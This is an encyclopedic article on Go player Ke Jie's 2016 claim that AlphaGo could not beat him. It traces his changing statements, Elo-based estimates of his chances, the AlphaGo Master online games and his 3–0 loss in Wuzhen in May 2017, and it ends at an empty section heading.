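# Ke Jie's 2016 claim that AlphaGo could not beat him

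## The claim of March 2016 and the match that prompted it

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional Go player, was 18 and ranked first in the world in March 2016. That month AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match in Seoul. During the match Ke wrote on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, that AlphaGo could not beat him. A stronger version beat him 3–0 in May 2017. Chinese magazines were still quoting Ke's post in 2026.

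### Go, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In Go (weiqi in Chinese, baduk in Korean), two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more area wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi. A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn and a Go player about 250, according to 科技日报 (2016), China's Science and Technology Daily. No computer can search every line of such a game, and programmers had no reliable way to judge an unfinished position. The best earlier programs beat top professionals only with four or five handicap stones, which the weaker side places before play starts. Tian (2016) recalled in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that many people had expected the gap to last another 10 to 30 years.

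AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search then followed the promising moves and likely replies many turns ahead. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on about 30 million moves by strong amateurs and then had it play against itself. In October 2015, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

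Google DeepMind (2016) announced that the Seoul match would use Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5 points and two hours per player. The games ran from 9 to 15 March. AlphaGo won the first three, Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo won the fifth. People now call the version of AlphaGo that played this match AlphaGo Lee.

Lee, aged 33, had 18 international titles and ranked fourth in the world. Ke had won eight of their ten games. He had turned professional at 11 and was the youngest player to have won three world titles.

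### What Ke said as the match went on

The day after the first game, Ke admitted in Shanghai Daily's *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie* that he had expected Lee to win 5–0. Lynn, a scholar of Korea at the University of British Columbia who wrote about the match when AlphaGo led 2–0, gave Ke's forecast as 5–0 or 4–1. But Ke did accept that Lee might lose. The World of Chinese, a Beijing magazine, quoted him before the match as saying that Go had held out for many years after chess fell to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and that this was already great even if Lee lost.

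Ke gave live commentary on game one for the Chinese broadcaster LeTV. After Lee resigned, Ke wrote on Weibo: 就算 AlphaGo 战胜了李世石，但它赢不了我. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊) printed this wording in 2026. The World of Chinese translated it as "Even though AlphaGo defeated Lee, it can't defeat me." The opening word, 就算, can also mean "even if", which fits better because Lee had lost only one of the five games at that point.

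Ke's boast implied that because he usually beat Lee, a program's ability to beat Lee did not prove that it could beat him. The post spread quickly. According to The World of Chinese, his Weibo following rose from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week. The match itself also drew huge interest, and Google reported 200 million page views on Weibo for the match's hashtag.

Ke also often talked this way. According to 新民周刊, before he played Lee in the final of a tournament whose last stage began in late 2015, he gave Lee a 5 percent chance of winning and said it was time for the legend to leave the stage. Lee replied that Ke was rather young to be calling himself king. Such forecasts were partly meant for the opponent and the public, which is a reason to give more weight to the figure Ke gave a day after the post.

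Ke Jie told Shanghai Daily on Thursday 10 March that he had underestimated AlphaGo. He had not wanted to play a computer he expected to beat 100 times out of 100, but he was now willing to try. He no longer felt the strong instinct of victory that he had against human players, and he put his chance of winning at 60 percent. He said that at the pace AI was improving, AlphaGo would soon beat all human players, perhaps in a few years or a few months.

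The post and the interview do not agree. A player who rates his chances at 60 percent expects to lose four games in ten, so he cannot consistently say that his opponent is unable to beat him. Ke also limited his claim to the version of the program then playing in Seoul, which he called no match for him "now", and he accepted that a later version might surpass every human within months.

His confidence dropped further after game three, in which AlphaGo withstood a strong attack from Lee. After studying the first three games, Ke said that AlphaGo had made no mistakes and that under the same conditions "it is highly likely that I can lose". This reversed the 60 percent estimate he had given at most four days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016) repeated Ke's remark in June.

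Then Lee won game four, on 13 March. His 78th move, a wedge in the centre of the board, turned around a game that commentators had thought lost. One move later, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. The estimate fell sharply around move 87, and AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. Ke regained his confidence. The Korean press quoted him as saying that if that day's play was AlphaGo's true strength, it did not deserve to play him.

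By the end of the match, Ke had settled between the two positions. "I believe I can beat it," he said in China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (17 March 2016). He argued that machines were strong in many ways but still had loopholes in certain calculations. He also said that his chances were shrinking and the future was hard to predict, because AlphaGo could teach itself and kept getting better.

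### Conflicting dates

Accounts differ on when Ke made the claim. China Daily dated "AlphaGo can't beat me" to before the match. The World of Chinese dated the post to "when AlphaGo finally won", which could mean the first game or the whole match. Shanghai Daily used nearly the same words as the headline for its Thursday interview, so a reader could easily take the post for a remark made on 10 March.

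Ke most likely made the claim on the evening of 9 March, after game one. 新民周刊 gives both that occasion and the original wording, although its article appeared ten years later. The timing also fits what Ke said in the interview. Before the match he expected Lee to win every game, so it would have been odd for him to promise then to beat a program that had beaten Lee. China Daily's article appeared much closer to the events, but its chronology is not fully reliable, since it also says AlphaGo defeated Lee on Sunday 13 March, the one day that Lee won.

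Reports have also tied the 60 percent figure to different points in the match. On 11 March, 박 wrote in the Korean outlet Aju News that Ke gave it in response to Lee's second defeat. The quotations came from Shanghai Daily, whose article mentions only the first game. Game two began at one in the afternoon, Seoul time, on the day of the interview, so Ke probably spoke before he knew the result. The timing matters a little because 60 percent would have been a bolder estimate after Lee had lost twice in a row.

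Some accounts give 60 to 70 percent instead. That range comes from a headline on the Chinese portal Sina, also dated 10 March and cited by Lynn. In it Ke asks whether the computer is invincible, answers that it must get past him first, and puts his chances at six or seven in ten. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on DeepMind's history published in November 2026, attached the same range to the May 2017 match in Wuzhen and described it as Ke's confident view beforehand. Ke had given that estimate fourteen months earlier. The error makes him look far more stubborn than he was, because by May 2017 he had already lost online games to AlphaGo Master, the stronger version.

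### The fear of being copied

Around the same time, however, Ke also said that he did not want to compete with AlphaGo because, judging by its games with Lee, it was weaker than he was, and because he did not want it to copy his style. SiliconANGLE took the quotation from the technology site Ars Technica and linked it to the first game. The British press had carried it by 11 March, and Ke referred to more than one game with Lee, which suggests that he may have said it after game two.

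It is hard to reconcile with the interview of 10 March, in which Ke said he wanted to play AlphaGo. Perhaps he changed his mind within a day or two, or perhaps he was bargaining in public. DeepMind was interested in a game. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he was willing for Ke to be AlphaGo's next opponent, and the DeepMind researcher Raia Hadsell asked on Facebook, "Up for a match, Ke Jie?"

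The worry about copying had little to do with how AlphaGo learned. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, Hassabis said before the match that the program would not change over the five games, because it needed several thousand games to improve. A short match against Ke would have given it almost nothing to copy. DeepMind's programmers could also have collected the published records of his tournament games, whether or not he agreed to play. Ke was right that the program would go on improving, but it did so mainly by playing against itself.

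### How his view compared with others

Before the match, nearly every professional sided with Lee Sedol. In *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported for the Associated Press that Lee Sedol himself expected to win easily but was less sure about winning a rematch a year later. Some AI researchers agreed with the players. In an interview published on the day of game one, Zhou Zhihua, a professor of computer science at Nanjing University, told the Chinese news site Ifeng that AlphaGo would lose 0–5 or 1–4 (朱, 2016).

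Zhou's argument was technical. He said that when a program learns by playing itself, two copies supply each other with training examples, which works only while both copies are good and quite different from each other. As they improve they become alike, and progress stops. He compared them to two children at the lowest amateur dan grade, who might reach the second by playing each other but would never reach the fourth or fifth, even with ten million games a day. On this view, the number of top players' games available to learn from limited how strong AlphaGo could become. Ke offered no theory of machine learning, but his forecast that the program might surpass all humans within months was more accurate.

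Ke's confidence still seemed reasonable after game one. Jiang Zhujiu, a professional of the highest rank, ninth dan, told Ifeng that he had not expected the computer to win the opening game and had thought it might win the fifth. He found Lee's errors strange. Myungwan Kim, another professional, said on a livestream that Lee and AlphaGo were almost at the same level and that AlphaGo might be slightly weaker, according to SiliconANGLE. If AlphaGo played at about Lee's level, Ke had good reason to think he would win, since he beat Lee in four out of five games.

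Opinion moved away from Ke's claim over the next three days. Lynn reported that Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player, called the first two results "frightening". In an American Go Association report after game three, Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match, noted that Lee had at last played in his own style and that AlphaGo had been ready for everything. The Korean-born professional An Younggil and the commentator David Ormerod now judged the program stronger than any known human player. Ke admitted around this time that he would probably lose, which was close to the general view.

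The Xinhua reporter 王 (2016) wrote in *围棋的美丽新世界* that by 16 March most of the leading players in China and Korea had accepted AlphaGo's strength. Ke was the exception, still sure that he could win. Kim Ji-seok, one of Korea's best players, thought that AlphaGo could give him a two-stone handicap. Yu Bin, a ninth-dan player, believed that it now understood the game better than humans did. Tang Weixing, a former world champion, wanted a copy to practise against every day.

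Lee's win on 13 March nevertheless gave some support to Ke's side of the argument. Qu Jian, in a commentary printed beside Wang's in the same newspaper, described how professionals had gone from certainty before the match to despair at 0–3 and then to some hope after the last two games. They now saw a weakness in AlphaGo's play in open, complicated positions. Hassabis said AlphaGo also made a serious mistake early in game five, but it still won. Ke was therefore right that the program had loopholes, but he had less reason to believe that he could find one in a given game or that DeepMind would not fix them before he played it.

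### What a 60 percent chance amounts to

Go players' strength can be put on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives each side's expected chance of winning. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's chance E of winning a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turned around, the formula gives the lead that a stated chance implies:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

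For Ke's 60 percent, E / (1 − E) is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and 400 times that is about 70 points. At 70 percent, the top of the range in the Sina headline, the lead would be about 147 points. If the boast "it can't beat me" means that Ke would lose one game in a hundred, he needed a lead of about 800 points.

GoRatings, a website that calculates professional players' ratings from their results, listed AlphaGo in fourth place with 3,533 points after game four. Ke would have needed a rating near 3,603 to match his own estimate, and about 4,330 to match the boast as read above. China Daily reported AlphaGo's points but not Ke's. *柯洁战胜唐韦星* (2016), a November report in the Shanghai evening paper 新民晚报, gives the order after the match as Ke, AlphaGo, Lee. The public ratings thus supported Ke's view that he was still ahead.

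AlphaGo's ranking was not very reliable because it was based on so few games. The win in game five was enough to move AlphaGo from fourth to second.

Results against Lee provide a simple check on Ke's estimate that he had a 60 percent chance against AlphaGo. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee and Ke won eight of his ten, so both scored 80 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 241 Elo points over Lee. By that measure Ke and AlphaGo were equally strong, and each should have expected to win half their games against the other. Ke's estimate was therefore only slightly high, and he made it after the first of AlphaGo's five games.

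But a score of 4–1 is compatible with very different strengths. If two players were equally strong, each would have a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19 percent, of winning at least four games out of five. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee in a game runs from about 28 percent to more than 99, so AlphaGo may have been anywhere from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to 900 stronger. The interval for Ke's chance of beating Lee, based on their ten games, is also wide, from about 44 to 97 percent. These calculations treat every game as an independent trial at fixed odds, which is roughly reasonable for AlphaGo, since it did not change during the match, but less so for Lee, who was learning about his opponent as he played.

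The professionals could study every move as well as the score, and Ke's opinion swung between 10 and 17 March in response to what he saw on the board. Yet players of similar rank studied the moves and reached opposite conclusions within a week, from Kim Ji-seok's two stones to Ke's belief that he would win.

Zhou Zhihua had considered the match unfair to Lee, because DeepMind could study Lee's recent games but Lee could not see AlphaGo's. Years earlier, Zhou had found the Go program Shoutan (手谈) difficult for a game or two, until he learned its weaknesses and could give it a nine-stone handicap. As a fairer test, he proposed that DeepMind put AlphaGo online and let professionals play it for a while. If they still thought it belonged at the top, he would accept their verdict. DeepMind did something similar around New Year 2017, with a new version of the program and with Ke among its opponents.

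## From the claim to the eve of the match, April 2016 to May 2017

### The match that did not happen in 2016

By the end of May 2016, Ke's supporters expected him to play a Go program that autumn. Liu (2016), in *World's top Go player hopes to beat AI computer in China*, traced the rumour to a Weibo post, apparently by Ke's official fan club, which said the match would take place in October in the island province of Hainan. Yu Lei, a vice-president of the phone maker Gionee, said an October match with AlphaGo was very likely. Gionee had signed an endorsement deal with Ke during the Seoul match, so it stood to gain from the publicity. The company NovuMind said it would hold a match between Ke and its own program.

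Guo (2016) reported in *Top Go player likely to compete with AlphaGo within this year* that Yang Jun'an, party chief of China's state centre for board and card games, had discussed the rumoured match at a news conference in Wuxi on 4 June. Yang said that the Chinese Weiqi Association had been in touch with AlphaGo's team, which was willing to play, and that the match might take place before the end of the year. On 6 June Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote on Twitter that "we've not decided yet what to do next". Engadget had already reported in *Google's Deepmind AI will play Go against the world number one* (2016) that the match would take place, and its editors added his denial at the end of the article.

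Ke's own view by then is unclear. Liu and Guo both described him as confident, but they relied on the fan club's account of his Weibo posts, an account that closely resembles his boast in March. Android Authority's *Go champion of the world wants a piece of Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) reported that he admitted underestimating AlphaGo and still thought he could beat it, as he had told Shanghai Daily on 10 March. Reporters were probably repeating old remarks.

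In June, Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, told an audience in the Netherlands that DeepMind had fixed the weakness that Lee exposed in game four. That weakness had been one reason for Ke's confidence. Ke remained the best human player. He beat Lee 2–1 in the semi-final of the Samsung Cup, a major international tournament, and won the title on 8 December.

### Sixty games online

On 29 December 2016, an account called Magister began playing professionals on the Go server Tygem. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to another server, FoxGo, on 1 January 2017. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, and many players soon suspected it was a computer. By 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none. Hassabis then confirmed that both names belonged to a new version of AlphaGo, now known as AlphaGo Master.

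The games were very fast. In most of the first 30, each player had three 20-second periods. A period was used up only if a move took longer than 20 seconds, and a player who used up all three lost. From 1 January players also had one minute at the start, and the periods were usually 30 seconds long. Master won 45 games by resignation, one on time, and the other 14 after a count, by between half a point and 7.5 points.

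Ke lost three of the 60 games. On 30 December he lost the first by 5.5 points after 228 moves and resigned the second after 128. On 3 January he resigned the third after 178 moves. The World of Chinese counted only two losses, perhaps because the first two came on the same day. *Who's next?* (Gong, 2017) counts 61 games instead of the usual 60 because it includes a draw that resulted from a lost connection.

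Ke knew in advance that Master was a version of AlphaGo, but its strength still shook him. Ali Jabarin, another professional, met him after a defeat and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating "it's too strong" (Morris, 2017, *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*).

Ke wrote on Weibo that people had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, but computers had now shown that humans were "completely wrong". He added that no human had even "touched the edge of the truth of Go". HPCwire's *Humans Beware There's a New Alpha Dog on the Go Block* (2017) took this translation from the Wall Street Journal. The post went further than his March 2016 statement that a program might soon play better than any human, because he was now saying that human players, himself included, had misunderstood the game.

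He still hoped to win a game. On 4 January, after the program's identity came out, he wrote that he would have used "the one last move" if he had not been in hospital. He had spent a week preparing it. Quartz took the post to mean that he wanted a fourth game. By "move" he presumably meant a plan, since a player can't prepare a single move without knowing the position. He had therefore gone from expecting to win most games to hoping that one surprise would work.

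Quartz noted that Ke was still a few dozen points above AlphaGo in the public rankings, presumably because they did not count unofficial online games.

### What had changed in the program

David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, explained the new version, Master, in a talk in Wuzhen on 24 May 2017, the day after Ke's first official game. Andy Okun covered the talk for the American Go E-Journal in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (2017). DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo Lee on human games, but it trained Master's networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, because these were now the best examples available.

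Human play still influenced the program indirectly. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, a summary of DeepMind's paper on the next version, that every version before AlphaGo Zero had started by learning from human games. Even so, Master's results are strong evidence against Zhou Zhihua's prediction that self-play would soon stop producing progress. Accounts differ on whether the program's architecture was new. Hassabis described it as new and more powerful, while *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, describes the basic architecture as unchanged.

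Master also needed much less computing power than AlphaGo Lee, a tenth as much according to Silver. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and Master ran on four in a single machine. The American Go E-Journal reported that Master used one TPU, but DeepMind's chart shows four, which also fits Silver's "one tenth" better. Master was therefore stronger because it judged positions and chose moves better, not because it had more hardware.

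DeepMind put the improvement at more than 1,000 Elo points. *Learning to Play* gives Master's rating as 4,858, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of weaknesses in Go programs, gives AlphaGo Lee's as 3,739. Both figures agree with the chart that Silver and Hassabis published. The gap is 1,119 points, and the Elo formula turns it into the weaker side's chance of winning a game:

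E = 1 / (1 + 10^(1119/400)) ≈ 1 / 628 ≈ 0.0016

AlphaGo Lee should thus beat Master in about 0.16 percent of games, or one in 628.

### What the ratings meant for Ke

Ke and AlphaGo Lee had each won 80 percent of their games against Lee Sedol, so they looked about equally strong. If they were, the gap DeepMind measured between AlphaGo Lee and Master would also apply to Ke, and he would have a 0.16 percent chance in each game against Master and about a 0.5 percent chance of winning at least one game out of three. His friend Gu Li, a former world number one who had himself lost to Master, put the chance of one win in three at 10 percent. That works out at about 3.5 percent per game, or a gap of roughly 580 points, about half of what DeepMind measured.

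But DeepMind's scale is based mainly on games between programs, from the older Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points to AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000, and was not designed to predict Ke's results. Its link to human strength came from AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee. *Learning to Play* describes 4,858 as a rating achieved "against the online pros", but 60 wins out of 60 cannot produce such a precise figure. They show only that the winner is much stronger, and a rating of 6,000 would explain them equally well.

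Comparing Ke with Master through AlphaGo Lee and Lee Sedol also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* used a similar chain to compare another program with Lee and urged caution for this reason. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes a case where the assumption failed, involving the program Zen and two AlphaGo variants, one using only a value network and the other only a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent. No single list of ratings can describe these circular results, and Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Ke's disadvantage was probably too large for such an effect to make him the favourite, but his true chance could have been several times higher or lower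 than 0.16 percent.

Silver also expressed the improvement in handicap stones. When DeepMind tested its versions against each other, AlphaGo Lee could give three stones to AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015. Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. This would be an enormous gap among top professionals. Ke compared a three-stone handicap to letting an enemy stab you three times before a duel.

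Silver warned that the figure did not necessarily apply to games against humans. Professionals suggested that this was because AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, and so played safe, slack moves when it was ahead. A version that started with three extra stones might waste its lead in a way that a strong human would not. The measure is also inconsistent with the Elo ratings, since a three-stone difference corresponded to about 600 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee but about 1,100 between AlphaGo Lee and Master.

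The online games are more direct evidence, because Master played them against people. Suppose that every opponent had the same chance p of winning. The probability of 60 straight losses is then (1 − p)^60, and the highest p that keeps this at 5 percent or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

At 95 percent confidence, the results allow a human win rate of up to about 5 percent, or a rating gap of at least 516 points. Gu Li's estimate falls within that limit. However, the opponents ranged from first-dan professionals to Ke, who may have had a better chance than most.

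Ke's own three losses to Master are weak evidence by themselves. Even with the 60 percent chance per game that he had estimated against AlphaGo Lee, he would lose three in a row 6.4 percent of the time. The other 57 games made such an estimate untenable against Master.

The time limits left Ke some hope. A human with 20 or 30 seconds per move cannot check complicated positions properly. DeepMind described the online games as unofficial tests and, according to IBTimes UK, looked forward to "official, full-length games" later in 2017. But a longer game gives the program more time too, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that Go programs' ratings rise steadily each time their thinking time is multiplied. Ke could expect to play better in a slow game, but the gap would not necessarily narrow.

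He also had to judge his chances without most of these figures. Silver announced the three-stone result only after game one, and DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

### From the announcement to the eve of the match

In April 2017 DeepMind announced a five-day event in Wuzhen, a canal town near Shanghai, from 23 to 27 May. Its main attraction was a three-game match between AlphaGo and Ke. In *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players*, DeepMind praised Ke's "unshakable confidence". It also published a 2016 photograph of Ke and three other players explaining one of AlphaGo's games with Lee to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a Beijing Go school.

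By then Ke sounded much less confident than the announcement suggested. Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) quoted him saying after the Master games that he did not think he would "be able to win easily". Taken literally, this left open a hard-fought win. At a press conference before the match, he said he would "play for the best and prepare for the worst".

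According to Caixin Global's *World Champ No Match for Artificial Intelligence in Game of Go* (2017), Ke said on a television programme about culture that he was not afraid of losing and being ridiculed, but that his loss might represent "the loss of something forever". His boast had made ridicule likely and encouraged the idea that the whole contest between humans and AI at Go depended on him.

Around midnight before game one, Ke published a letter on Weibo titled "The Last Battle", which Quartz's *The future belongs to AI* translated in full. He wrote that, win or lose, these would be his last three games against artificial intelligence, because AI was improving far faster than people had imagined. Even the weaker programs FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Zen, from Japan, were already very strong. Ke had once beaten FineArt with "mirror Go", in which a player copies the opponent's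 moves on the opposite side of the board, so he had some reason to believe that a strong program could have a blind spot.

"I believe the future belongs to AI," Ke wrote. He called AlphaGo a cold machine with no love for Go and said its only passion might come from an overheating processor. He promised to fight it with all of his own passion. He did not predict a win and said he would not care about the result.

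## The three games in Wuzhen, May 2017

### The terms and the odds

Ke and AlphaGo Master played on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Each side had three hours for its moves, an hour more than in Seoul, and White received 7.5 points of komi. The winner's prize was $1.5 million, and Ke would get $300,000 if he lost.

In an interview with Chinese Business View, a newspaper in Shaanxi province, Gu Li gave Ke a 10 percent chance of winning one of the three games. Sixth Tone reported that some people found even these odds generous. Fans joked that Ke's only chance was to unplug the machine.

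### Game one, 23 May

Ke played Black and opened like AlphaGo, placing his second stone on a 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. A stone there takes the corner territory at once but has little influence on the rest of the board. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, called the opening highly unusual for Ke and noted that AlphaGo favoured the point.

At move 7 he played a 3-3 point again, this time more radically, in a corner where AlphaGo already had a stone. Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English, said the move had been unheard of before the Master games, and the professional Xu Ying recalled that teachers never let children invade a corner so early. Ke, who in March 2016 had worried about AlphaGo copying him, said after the game that he had copied AlphaGo on purpose to see how it would deal with its own strategy.

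The experiment gave Ke no advantage. AlphaGo's move 54 shocked him by cutting his stones on the left side into two groups. He told reporters that the move would never occur in a game between humans, but that when he analysed it later he found it very good because it served at least two purposes.

The game lasted 289 moves and about four and a quarter hours. Ke had 13 minutes left at the end, while AlphaGo had used less than half of its time. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. The two scores here added up to 361, the number of points on the board. Ke had 184, which left 177 for AlphaGo:

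Black (Ke): 184

White (AlphaGo): 177 + 7.5 = 184.5

Ke lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin. With one more point on the board, he would have won by a point and a half, with 185 to AlphaGo's 176 + 7.5 = 183.5.

The game was much less close than that. Hassabis explained at the press conference that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", regardless of the size of its lead. It would choose a move that leads to a half-point win 99 times in 100 over one that leads to a ten-point win 95 times in 100, so its lead tends to shrink towards the end. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) pointed out that this habit had not shown in the match against Lee Sedol, because all five games ended in resignation. Master's narrow wins online had already hinted at it.

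A small margin against such an opponent is therefore weak evidence of how close the game was, and expert observations during play are better evidence. Redmond judged that AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, and the Go programmer Anders Kierulf wrote that Ke never seemed to have a real chance (Garlock, 2017, *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*).

Ke did not use the half-point margin as an excuse. He said that AlphaGo had still played quite like a human the year before but had now become "like a god of Go". KQED's *'Like a God,' Google AI Beats Human Champ of Notoriously Complex 'Go'* reported this remark after game one. Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) placed a version of it after game two, so he may have repeated it. He also said that AlphaGo was improving too fast and was like a different player from the year before.

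That explanation agrees with DeepMind's measurements of the two versions and does not contradict his claim of March 2016. Ke now accepted that he was weaker than Master, but the best human might still have beaten the earlier version, which played "quite like a human".

Ke repeated that he would stop playing AI after this match because the gap was becoming too great. The American Go Association reported that he planned to concentrate on human opponents and use the software as a teacher.

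### Game two, 25 May

Many people expected Ke to try mirror Go, which had worked for him against FineArt. Playing White, he instead made the position as complicated as he could from the start. The plan was reasonable because AlphaGo had looked weakest in such positions in Seoul, and nobody outside DeepMind had been able to test the fixes in a slow game.

For a long time the plan seemed to work. The Macau Daily Times (2017) reported Hassabis as saying that, by AlphaGo's own evaluation, Ke played the first 50 moves perfectly, and that the first 100 or so were the closest anyone had come against the Master version. "Perfectly" presumably means that none of Ke's moves raised AlphaGo's estimate of its own chance of winning. This evaluation measures agreement with AlphaGo and could miss a move that was better than any the program had evaluated. Ke had also studied the Master games closely, so some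 of the agreement may have come from imitation. Still, no top professional had played as well against Master in its 60 online games.

By the middle of the game there were seven groups of stones on the left and lower sides, all connected with one another and none safe from capture. The fight included a ko, a position in which the players could take a single stone back and forth forever if the rules did not forbid immediate recapture. A player who wants to retake the stone must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Ke was prepared to give up the ko and two of his groups to capture two larger AlphaGo groups in the upper left.

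AlphaGo ended the ko at move 137 by connecting its stones. This gave Ke a great deal in the lower left but gained AlphaGo even more in the lower right. Ke needed all of the upper left to make up the difference, but he could not take it and resigned after move 155. Redmond had noticed AlphaGo simplifying the position and called it a bad sign for the human player. By then Ke had used about twice as much time as AlphaGo.

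Ke told reporters that in the middle of the game he had thought he was very close to winning and could feel his heart thumping. He said he then made some "stupid moves", perhaps because he was too excited, and he called this the biggest weakness of human beings. The World of Chinese reported that he sometimes clutched his chest as he played. Yang Rong, a retired professional who had captained Ke's team in 2013, agreed that Ke had had a real chance and that his emotions had spoiled it.

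Hassabis's account only partly supports them. He said that the game was close for about 100 moves, not that Ke was ahead. Nerves can explain a mistake late in the game, but a player with little time left and seven unsettled groups on the board is likely to make mistakes anyway. Even so, Ke came closest in this game to what he had promised in 2016. Lian Xiao, another leading Chinese professional, said that nobody could do as well as Ke had.

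Ke said that before AlphaGo appeared, he had thought he knew half of the truth of Go. He now put his knowledge at two percent, on a scale where knowing the basic rules counted as one percent.

### Game three, 27 May

Ke took White again, as the two sides had agreed after game two. In 2016 he had won 81 percent of his games with White and 65 percent with Black. But he fell behind almost immediately. An hour after the game began at 10:30, at move 38, Nie Weiping arrived to commentate and announced that Black had already won. Nie, a vice-president of the Chinese Weiqi Association, was the most famous Chinese player of the 1980s and had helped make Go popular in China. Ke had trained at his school. According to CGTN's *Glorious still is Ke Jie despite 0-3 loss to AlphaGo*, Nie compared the contest to a race between a car and a plane.

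Ke left the stage for nearly 20 minutes during the game, and word spread through the audience that he was crying. He then returned and resumed play. The margin narrowed in the endgame, but CGTN's reporter thought that AlphaGo was giving up territory to keep the position stable, as it had probably done in game one. Ke resigned after move 209 by placing two stones on the board. According to the International Go Federation's *The Curtain comes down on Ke jie-AlphaGo Match*, AlphaGo had been in full control throughout.

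Ke apologised at the press conference. "I wish I could have done better," he said, adding that he could predict only half of AlphaGo's moves (China Daily, *AlphaGo sweeps world's best Go-player Ke Jie 3-0*, 2017). He called the program "too perfect" and said that his opening had been horrible and could not be repaired.

The same day, he told the state broadcaster CGTN that the gap between him and AlphaGo was too large to close in his lifetime, as Gong reported in *Ke Jie wants you to know weiqi is fun*. DeepMind had shown him ten games AlphaGo played against itself, and his first impression was that he did not understand them. He needed time to recover from what he called "a real collapse".

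In that interview he also made fun of his old boast. He said Go was not only for smart people and offered himself as proof: "No smart person will bluff on the Internet like me, right?" The word "bluff" could mean that he had never fully believed what he wrote in March 2016, which would fit the 60 percent he gave Shanghai Daily a day later. It is weak evidence, though, because he was joking within hours of a painful defeat, fourteen months after the boast.

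### The response in China

Most people in China could not watch the games live. Shortly before game one, the authorities banned live coverage in any form, including text commentary and photographs, according to a directive that circulated online. Some streaming sites got round the ban by copying the moves onto their own boards. In Martin (2017), *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again*, one Weibo user complained of losing the chance to see a historic moment. Google said 60 million people in China had watched the Seoul match online.

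The government gave no reason for the censorship. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* suggested that the government feared a humiliating loss for a national champion in a game invented in China. Others pointed to its quarrel with Google, which had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking. Three journalists told Quartz that their orders also banned any mention of Google's name. That favours the second explanation, because leaving out the company's name would not soften Ke's defeat. Neither explanation accounts for the authorities' decision to let Google hold the event.

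News of the result spread anyway, and some people used it to mock Ke. Wang Sicong, the son of the property billionaire Wang Jianlin, asked on Weibo what had become of the cockiness Ke had shown when Lee lost. Another user called Ke the greatest braggart he had ever seen. But most commenters supported Ke, and many called him a hero. Wang's post drew wide condemnation and later disappeared from his account, as The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy* (2017) reported.

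Ke's post was only about AlphaGo, but foreign and Hong Kong newspapers, which also brought up the boast, broadened it to computers in general. The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind* reported that a year earlier Ke had insisted no computer could ever outplay him. Martin's report for Agence France-Presse said Ke had claimed he would never lose to a machine.

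National feeling also showed after game two. A Chinese reporter from CGTN questioned Ke in rapid English, and he replied that a Chinese reporter should ask a Chinese player questions in Chinese. CGTN apologised. Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ's Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) found that many readers thought the fuss was overdone and blamed his reply on the strain of losing.

People disagreed about what the defeat meant for Go. Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, called developing AlphaGo meaningless because the pleasure of Go was in waiting for an opponent's mistakes, and AI made none. Nie wanted AlphaGo to coach professionals. A columnist for EyeShenzhen (2017) complained that people had swung almost overnight from contempt for AI to despair. Ke's statements had shifted just as much over more than a year.

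### AlphaGo's retirement

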